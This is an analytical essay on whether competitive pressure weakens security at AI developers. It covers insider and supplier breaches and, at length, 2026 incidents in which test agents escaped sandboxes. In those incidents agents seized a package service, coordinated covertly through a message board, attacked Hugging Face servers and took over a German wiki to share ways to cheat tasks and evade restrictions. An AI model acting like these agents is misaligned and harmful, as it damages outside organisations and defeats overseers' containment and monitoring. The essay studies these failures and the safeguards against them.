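A foreign state may also try to recruit a developer's staff. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan had joined the company in July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings there. OpenAI found the recorder about two days after it was installed.

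Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan is charged with secret recording, not espionage or theft. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in November, and prosecutors have since asked for him to be returned to custody, as KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI rushed its checks when it hired him.

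William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years until early 2024. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024, he said there were long periods when vulnerabilities would have let him or "hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, and that the whole industry had incentives to develop AI quickly. That criticism was mainly about testing models for dangerous capabilities, so it does not establish why the access controls were weak. Saunders had left the company and was publicly critical of it, but he was testifying to Congress about systems he knew. No theft is known to have resulted from the weak controls.

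### How much of this comes from competition

| Case | Was a known safeguard missing or late? | Was time or competition the reason? | Did the gap contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Yes, access without handing over the weights | Unknown; Meta wanted to help researchers | Yes |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | Partly; monitoring missed the copying | Unknown, but it began before ChatGPT | Yes |
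| OpenAI's access controls, before 2024 | Yes, according to Saunders | Possibly | No known theft |
| xAI's engineer, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown, though a rival's job offer may have supplied the motive | Unknown |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Yes, sending less personal data | Unknown | Yes, it exposed more data |
| Mythos access, 2026 | Probably, separate permission for each model | Unknown | Probably |
| TanStack and OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, new download settings | Unknown | Yes |
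| Fireworks, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cathedral's test, 2026 | Probably, tighter control of outside software | Unknown | Probably |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Companies outside the AI industry also suffer breaches through their suppliers. In 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, and breached hundreds of organisations, including government agencies, banks and hospitals. Nolan reports that the attack affected nearly 100 million people. Any company that uses contractors and shared software bears this risk, so a supplier breach at an AI developer is not in itself evidence of haste.

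Competition probably adds to the ordinary risk by making developers depend on young suppliers. Mercor reached a $10 billion valuation within three years because AI companies wanted a lot of expert training data quickly. A company growing that fast has little time to build a mature security team. Its customers could produce more of the data themselves, but hiring and managing thousands of specialists would take time, and their rivals might get ahead in the meantime.

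Several developers also use the same suppliers, so one breach can expose secrets from competing companies at once. A specialist supplier can still be the safer choice if it protects data better than its customers would. The number of contractors a developer uses is therefore weak evidence of recklessness. Stronger evidence would be that a developer gave a contractor access before finishing its usual security checks to start a project sooner, but there is no public evidence that this happened in any of these cases.

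### When rivalry makes a developer lock down

Competition can also lead a developer to restrict access. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security over fears of foreign spying. The work had begun in 2024 but sped up after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models.

OpenAI limited which employees could learn about sensitive projects. While it was developing the model code-named Strawberry, staff had to check that colleagues were part of the project before discussing it in shared offices. The company also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, required fingerprint scans to enter certain rooms and blocked internet connections it had not specifically approved.

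These measures address the kind of weakness that Saunders described, but they also slowed work. One person told the newspaper that employees could at first see either everything or nothing, which must have made it harder for teams to help one another. OpenAI accepted the slowdown while its competitors were catching up, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the simplest version of the haste claim were true.

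OpenAI may have had reasons other than DeepSeek. It had hired a new security chief in October 2024 and was growing fast, and US officials were warning technology companies about Chinese espionage. Other developers faced the same rivals but acted at different times. Anthropic, for example, listed a similar block on outgoing connections among the improvements it made in 2026. How soon a developer reacts to a threat from rivals may depend as much on its managers as on how strong the competition is.

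## Security failures while testing new models

In 2025, OpenAI restricted its own staff because it feared spies. A year later, AI models it was testing broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI did not find out for about a week. This containment failure provides unusually direct evidence about haste, because OpenAI published a dated account of its decisions and journalists have seen e-mails in which employees warned executives beforehand.

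### Why test environments are partly open

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to find out how well it can attack computer systems. Researchers give the model hacking exercises and switch off some of its safeguards, because they learn little about its ability if it refuses. OpenAI ran such tests without the classifiers that block hacking work in its products, according to its August 2026 technical report. With safeguards off, the test environment is the main barrier preventing a capable model from attacking outside computers.

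New models are usually tested in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Sealing it completely would be safest, but some tasks require software packages or web pages, and researchers would lose time if they had to prepare every file in advance. OpenAI let its sandboxes fetch packages from a shared internal service that could reach the internet. Some sandboxes also had limited web access. The company said these rules balanced security and usefulness, given what it knew about the threat at the time.

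Speed also affects how carefully researchers check the tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI reported that at this scale it is hard to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. ExploitGym, the hacking test at the centre of the incident, had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Its creators had suspected that some were impossible. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another came from those 198. Removing them might have prevented much of the trouble, but researchers have a reason to keep unsolved tasks, since a stronger model may solve them.

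Some safeguards would also distort the measurement. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But researchers who want to measure a model's full capabilities have reason to test it without them.

Monitoring has much less of this drawback. Another AI model can read the first model's reasoning as it is written and alert a person to anything dangerous, without interfering with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already monitored many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents this way, but not the tests in this incident. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It had improved those monitors with hindsight, so the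 versions it had in July might have done worse.

The main drawback of monitoring is that it takes computing power researchers could otherwise use to train or test models. A company in a close race might be reluctant to give that up. But monitoring wouldn't have required OpenAI to cancel a test or weaken its results, so going without it is harder to defend than switching off other safeguards.

### The decisions before the break-in

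The models in the tests worked as agents, meaning that they carried out long tasks with software tools and little human direction. Many ran at once on separate exercises. This is the sequence of decisions in OpenAI's report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
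| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | It took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began rebuilding |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | It resumed the hacking tests |
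| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a breach | It asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents | It began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | It told the public |

The first warning signs came earlier in May. On 8 May, an agent in training could not open the files its task required and tried unsuccessfully to get around the network restrictions. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service and were leaving one another messages there, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

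In hindsight, the advice of 27 June was a mistake, but responders also deal with many alerts that turn out to be harmless. Suppose stopping a test to investigate delays research by one day, while ignoring a real problem leads to an incident that delays it by 14. Stopping is then the better choice if more than one such alert in 14 is real. Competition makes both delays more harmful in the same proportion, so it should not change a well-informed company's choice. It could still sway a responder who expects complaints about a late test and does not expect an incident. The calculation also leaves out Hugging Face's losses. If they were as large as OpenAI's, stopping would be best for society whenever more than one alert in 28 was real.

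Agents used the package service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, and responders discovered the agents' unauthorised access while restoring the service. Without the outage, OpenAI might have continued the tests for some time without knowing that the agents had administrator control.

The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse than the advice of 27 June, because by then responders had evidence of a serious compromise in a system that the test agents used. They blocked the known route and told the software's maker about the flaw, but OpenAI still relied on the sandbox to contain models tasked with finding weaknesses. On 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route.

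OpenAI has not explained why it resumed so soon, and its report does not mention a deadline. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a planned launch of that model cannot have been the reason. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part in the tests and the attack. A longer pause could also have delayed work on other models.

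Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reviewed the incident and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

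OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or how its products worked. Most of the immediate harm therefore fell outside the company, and customers had little direct reason to leave.

Forlini reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period began on the day the tests resumed, so the review left out the warnings in May, the advice of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July. The decisions from before the tests resumed matter most for judging whether OpenAI acted in haste, and the fullest public account of them comes from OpenAI itself.

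That account is fairly self-critical, however. OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It blamed poor communication and gaps in monitoring, but did not say whether pressure to move quickly had caused either.

### What employees say about the pressure

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the incident, according to a New York Times investigation, which The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In e-mails that New York Times reporters saw, the employees said they were concerned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

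Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company then added no security measures. Marcus (2026) reproduces this part of the story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* and argues that the board should replace OpenAI's management.

The warnings are the best-supported part of this account, because they exist in writing and reporters have read them. It is less clear whether the executives replied in writing. The claim that nothing changed comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss the matter. They may not have known about every measure OpenAI took.

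*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) summarises the response of OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the company was committed to safety, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. Pusateri also said the company recognised it had to improve its safety work faster. The summary includes no denial that executives had given release dates as a reason to continue.

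The warnings match the later failure quite closely. The employees complained about monitoring during tests, and OpenAI has since admitted that its monitors did not cover the tests in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. But the published accounts do not name the models or tests that the employees meant, so the executives may have been discussing a commercial model with a launch date, while a research prototype did most of the damage. Their decision would still be linked to the attack if they rejected better monitoring for tests in general, because the prototype would then have gone unmonitored too.

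A company may also want to keep to a release date for reasons other than competition, such as having promised customers a product or having staff who are waiting to start the next project. Competition is probably part of the reason at OpenAI, since a late model loses some of its value when rivals' models improve, but the executives' reported reply did not mention competition.

Joshua Saxe, technology chief of the AI security company Abundant Security, told the New York Times that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown extremely fast over four years and cared more about beating rivals than protecting its infrastructure, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Saxe is an outsider whose company sells security. But outside researchers also told the newspaper that they had recently found flaws that exposed employees'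 internal messages, OpenAI's source code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI had at first dismissed their reports.

Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its security chief, made many of the everyday security decisions. Brockman's involvement could help security, because a president can delay a launch. But a president also has to think about launch dates, which could make it difficult for the security team to insist on a delay.

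Earlier testimony suggests that pressure to release had been growing for some time. Shortly before OpenAI released its o3 model, a person familiar with its testing complained that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster", according to Windows Central. The person considered the speed reckless and said testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. This complaint concerned testing whether the model was dangerous, not containing it. The person also attributed the hurry to demand, which would put some pressure on a company even without rivals.

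AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people familiar with the matter who said staff had raised concerns about security before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Competition was much less intense then, so the company's poor security habits may be older than the present race. The race could still have made them worse, or made managers less willing to spend time correcting them.

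Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, blamed both weak security and careless training that left the company's models inclined to behave dangerously. Kokotajlo has long criticised OpenAI, but he said other AI developers were not much better, 杨 reports.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that Google has disclosed a similar incident.

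TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* mentions that Anthropic's agents hacked three organisations. Anthropic disclosed this in July and attributed it to a misunderstanding with an outside firm.

Such a misunderstanding can easily arise when two companies share responsibility for a test, because the developer and the firm that supplies the exercise may each assume that the other has cut off the internet. Someone could check this in minutes by trying to open an outside website from the sandbox before the test begins, so a manager would have little reason to skip the check to save time. A busy team might forget it, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic's staff were hurrying.

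Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find the four tests in which its models had reached the open internet. No team could read that many, so a developer without automated searches could have had a similar incident without knowing. The timing of Anthropic's disclosure suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment may have prompted competitors to check their own tests more carefully.

The cause of Meta's incident is unclear, so it is not evidence for or against haste. Several developers had similar failures at around the same time, which suggests a common cause. But they were all testing much more capable models and competing with one another, so the timing is not enough to separate the effects of capability and competition.

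OpenAI had the most incidents, according to 杨, who counts more than ten, including cases of its models trying to break into organisations, inventing data and publishing files without permission. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. TechSpot reports that the authorities did not hear of the incident until September. OpenAI's count may be higher because its safeguards were worse, or because it ran more tests or searched its records more thoroughly.

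### How OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's reaction is some of the best evidence that a developer can put security ahead of speed while competing. When it disclosed the incident on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was introducing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It had blocked ExploitGym from running and, at first, denied its research sandboxes any outgoing connections. It later removed the package service from them. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype that had done most of the damage.

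On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and moved staff to security and safety work. Axios reported that OpenAI had also delayed Astra's release.

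OpenAI said this work came at significant cost and delayed its frontier research. It also tried to correct the failures of June and July by writing clearer rules about which warnings staff must pass on, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. On 27 June, the test had continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Now, after the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

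On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating made strong containment more urgent, since such a model is more likely to find any gap researchers leave.

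Another model escaped on 20 September. While trying to answer a research question, it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot.

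This was still much better than in July, when agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them. The monitoring that the employees had wanted appears to have worked, but the mechanism for acting on it did not. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a new training run instead of continuing to train the model that had escaped. 凤凰网 reports that the company announced it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

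During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any reinforcement learning on frontier models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI described safety cases of that quality as a future aim, because each increase in a model's ability can produce new and unexpected behaviour.

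OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the controls that followed. The company now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. This partly reverses an earlier compromise between security and usefulness, which let some tasks reach live websites. OpenAI also regularly has its strongest models try to escape the sandboxes so that staff can find gaps first.

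A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). It works through the computers that run the models and does not depend on each research team to build its own shutdown. If Control Room fails, frontier research models also stop producing output. The system addresses the kind of failure that let the September run continue, although OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot guarantee that its defences will hold against a more capable model.

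The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. OpenAI could still sell its existing models during that time, so the pauses cost much less than closing would have, but its competitors could continue training. The company itself describes the pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Like Anthropic's security effort in April, the pauses contradict the simplest version of the haste claim.

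However, the timing of the pauses also supports part of the claim about haste. In early July, while the problem was still private, OpenAI resumed testing within two days of finding the takeover. It accepted long delays only after its models had harmed another company and the incident had become public. By September it also faced a Senate investigation. The difference is partly explained by how much more OpenAI's leaders knew by August than on 7 July. But public attention had also made another incident far more damaging to the company, which would lead it to spend more on security even if its concern for outsiders had not changed.

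OpenAI, a leading developer, argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. In October, its paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act together on the pace of progress and for governments to change their incentives. OpenAI has an interest in this, since shared rules would slow its rivals too. Agreements between competitors also carry legal risks. According to TechSpot, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for a similar call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

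### Haste, poor coordination or surprise

OpenAI attributes much of the incident to surprise. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Surprise is a reasonable explanation for the first escapes in May, but a weaker one for the decision of 7 July, because by then OpenAI had its own evidence that the package service was insecure. ExploitGym was also meant to test whether models could exploit unknown weaknesses, so OpenAI should have planned for the possibility that they would.

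Poor coordination better explains what happened in June and early July. One team had seen the message board in late May, other staff handled the alert in June, and the leaders who dealt with the takeover in July did not know how the agents were communicating. If they had known, they might have realised that repairing a single flaw was not enough. OpenAI's new rules for passing on warnings suggest that the company also sees poor coordination as a cause.

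Poor coordination can itself result from haste. A company growing as fast as OpenAI may not have decided who should be told about an unusual alert. But large organisations that are not in a race also fail to pass on warnings. By the time of the September escape, OpenAI had slowed its research and assigned more people to security, yet it still left a gap in its network restrictions. Containing these models is evidently difficult even for a company that is trying hard.

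| Case | Was a known safeguard missing or late? | Was time or competition the reason? | Did the gap contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere | Probably in part; executives reportedly cited release dates | Yes |
| OpenAI's September escape, 2026 | Yes, a working automatic shutdown | Unknown; OpenAI had already slowed down | Yes, it prolonged the escape |
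| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Probably, a check that the tests were offline | Unknown; Anthropic cited a misunderstanding | Probably |
| Meta's tests, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Competition probably contributed to the Hugging Face incident if the e-mails were about the same kind of testing. Otherwise, its role is unknown, because OpenAI gave no reason for the missing monitors in its account. The internal messages from 27 June and from 5 to 7 July could settle this, since they should show whether anyone proposed waiting longer and what reason others gave for going ahead.

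## What the breach record can and cannot measure

The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face partly because the victim noticed it and announced it. Many breaches have no such victim, so someone at the company has to notice the breach, understand it and tell people who can act on it, and the company then has to decide to disclose it. Each step keeps some breaches out of the public record, so the known cases are an incomplete and probably unrepresentative sample.

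The losses at each stage compound. Suppose staff at Larkfield, the imaginary developer, notice 80% of its breaches, understand 70% of those, and report to executives 90% of the ones they understand. If the executives disclose half of those, the public learns of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 25%, of Larkfield's breaches.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and the board the same month, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The public learned of the breach about 15 months later from a New York Times story, which The Star republished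 as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

Two unnamed people told the newspaper that executives had kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign state. The executives therefore saw no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

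Because the breach involved no customer data, OpenAI had a good reason not to warn customers, but a weaker reason to tell nobody, since other developers might have had the same weakness. It is also hard to be sure who an intruder works for. OpenAI made that judgement without asking the police for help, and nobody has published the evidence behind it.

By contrast, OpenAI told the public within days when a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' payment details in March 2023. Many laws require companies to reveal breaches of personal data, but a private company can usually keep the theft of its own research secret. The public record therefore probably overrepresents breaches of customer data relative to thefts of research or model weights, which are the thefts that matter most in a race between developers.

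After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, argued in a memo to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company cited a leak of other information but that its real motive was political. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

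These accounts do not settle why he was dismissed. The dismissal came about a year after the intrusion, which is weak evidence against simple retaliation. But whatever the reason, employees who saw a colleague criticise security and later lose his job might hesitate to write a similar memo. If so, fewer warnings would reach the board and, eventually, the press.

The intrusion at OpenAI provides little evidence about whether haste weakens security. It happened soon after ChatGPT's launch, when the company was growing quickly, but nobody has said publicly how the hacker got in. It is therefore unknown whether OpenAI lacked a known safeguard, whether time pressure was the reason, and whether the gap contributed to the intrusion. Aschenbrenner's memo is evidence that an employee thought security was too weak, but the published account of the memo does not attribute the intrusion to competition.

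### The German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers, to exchange ways of cheating on their tasks and getting around the company's restrictions. DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). This containment failure was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

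A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison shows how someone can notice an incident without understanding it. The agents began posting on 24 May. On 2 June, the site's moderator noticed the posts and deleted them as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and some created backup copies when they saw the moderator deleting pages. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

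Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, which would mean someone there had noticed them by then. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, writes that no automated monitoring detected the activity. Both could be true if an employee found it by hand. OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the incident.

Two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters published their findings on 4 September. According to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept it private while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people told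 the reporters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said it had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and disclosing relevant incidents. After the story appeared, the company confirmed the incident and promised rules for disclosing similar ones. It argued that the industry had no standard for such disclosures (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*).

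The lack of a standard could explain why OpenAI did not know how much to publish, but it is a weaker excuse for not answering a direct question. US congressman Pat Ryan said that he and his colleague Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

OpenAI's agents were also unusually easy to identify because about half of them used names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". If another developer's agents had chosen ordinary usernames, the same failure might not have been connected to that developer. Von Arx and others found more cases once they knew what to look for. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that agents apparently built by OpenAI had reached 12 more websites. The known total rose in September because people were searching, so it is weak evidence of how many incidents happened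 that month.

Collecting press reports in a database introduces further errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the wiki incident in spring 2024, while its *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says it began in May 2023. A third summary, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), covers the same incident together with the Hugging Face attack. A researcher who relied on these summaries could count one incident three times and see a false trend.

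### When known breaches rise

Suppose the public hears of two breaches at AI developers in one year and eight in a later year. It looks as if security has become much worse, but these invented figures would produce the same increase:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 100 | 400 |
| True number of breaches | 8 | 16 |
| Share that becomes public | 25% | 50% |
| Known breaches | 2 | 8 |
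| True breaches per 100 systems | 8 | 4 |

Known breaches have quadrupled, but actual breaches have only doubled, and the rate per system has halved. Outsiders face twice as many breaches, so the danger to them has probably grown. The rate per system is the better measure of whether developers have become less careful, and it has improved.

Chance also has a large effect on such small numbers. If eight breaches occur and each has an independent 25% chance of becoming public, two will become public on average, but there is a 10% chance that none will and an 11% chance that four or more will. Two developers with equally good security could easily have very different public records.

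Several other things can change the number of known breaches even if developers take the same care as before:

- Targets become more valuable. A better model attracts more attackers, and it also attracts researchers who look for flaws, as DeepSeek discovered in January 2025.
- Attackers become stronger. Defences that were adequate two years earlier may fail against AI agents like those that Cathedral used against Anthropic.
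- Detection improves. A developer that searches its test records as thoroughly as Anthropic did will probably report more failures than one that does not.
- Journalists pay more attention. After a famous incident, a leak that would once have interested only specialists can become national news.

Competition's effect on security is especially hard to measure because competition can also affect disclosure. A company with close rivals may fear that customers will leave if it admits a breach. If strong competition doubled a group of developers' breaches from 10 to 20 a year but halved the share they disclosed from 40% to 20%, the public would hear of four breaches either way, and competition would appear to have no effect. The opposite error is also possible, because OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 may have prompted other developers to search their own records, which would make a competitive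 industry look less secure than one that discloses little.

Comparisons between developers have the same problem. When KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had avoided such failures. Meta and Google have since disclosed incidents. A ranking based on public incidents in July would have placed them above OpenAI and Anthropic because they had not yet reported any.

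How a breach becomes public also affects what people learn about its cause. Security companies usually describe the technical mistake, because they can see an open database but not the decision to skip a check. Former employees and anonymous staff are more likely to describe pressure from managers. The same breaches would therefore make haste look more common if staff had revealed most of them than if security companies had.

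The record is more useful for claims that need only one good example. The wiki incident shows that OpenAI's agents could write to an outside website for weeks, and the 2023 intrusion shows that a developer could keep a theft of technical secrets from the public for over a year. Known cases also give a minimum number of breaches, but finding the true rate, or showing that one developer is safer than another, would require an estimate of how many breaches each developer misses or conceals.

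### What developers have to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces the reporting section of California's frontier AI law, SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, summarises New York's equivalent. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the deadlines in the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. US securities law has separate rules for publicly traded companies.

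| Rule | What the company must report | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents" | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
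| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Serious incidents" | The European Commission's AI Office | Under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | What the Commission or the company chooses to reveal |
| US securities rules adopted in 2023 | Cyber incidents that matter to investors | Investors | Four business days after the company decides that the incident matters | A public filing |

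Both state laws also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The legal definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most of the breaches that concern security researchers. Under New York's RAISE Act, unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that California and Illinois use the same definition. A foreign government could therefore steal a developer's best model, and the developer would not have to report the theft in any of the three states unless it led to death or bodily injury.

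An early version of New York's bill, published by the State Senate, was broader. It listed theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them and their accidental release as safety incidents if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It would have covered some thefts before anyone was hurt, when a warning is most useful.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face probably fell outside the California law too. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody reported such harm. The fourth category covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

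KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the researchers designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to make models deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena think the law's condition of a greater risk of catastrophe is the hardest to meet, since the attack caused limited financial damage and injured nobody. It is therefore uncertain whether the law applied, and a developer that wanted to keep a similar attack private would have a reasonable legal argument for doing so.

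Even if the California law had applied, it would not have made the attack public. A report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public would have had to wait for the state's anonymised summary in 2027, which may not contain enough detail to identify the attack.

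Penalties for staying silent differ widely too. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expects a breach to drive away many customers would have much more reason to take the European rule seriously than New York's.

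The EU's rules probably cover more incidents, though their limits are also unclear. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

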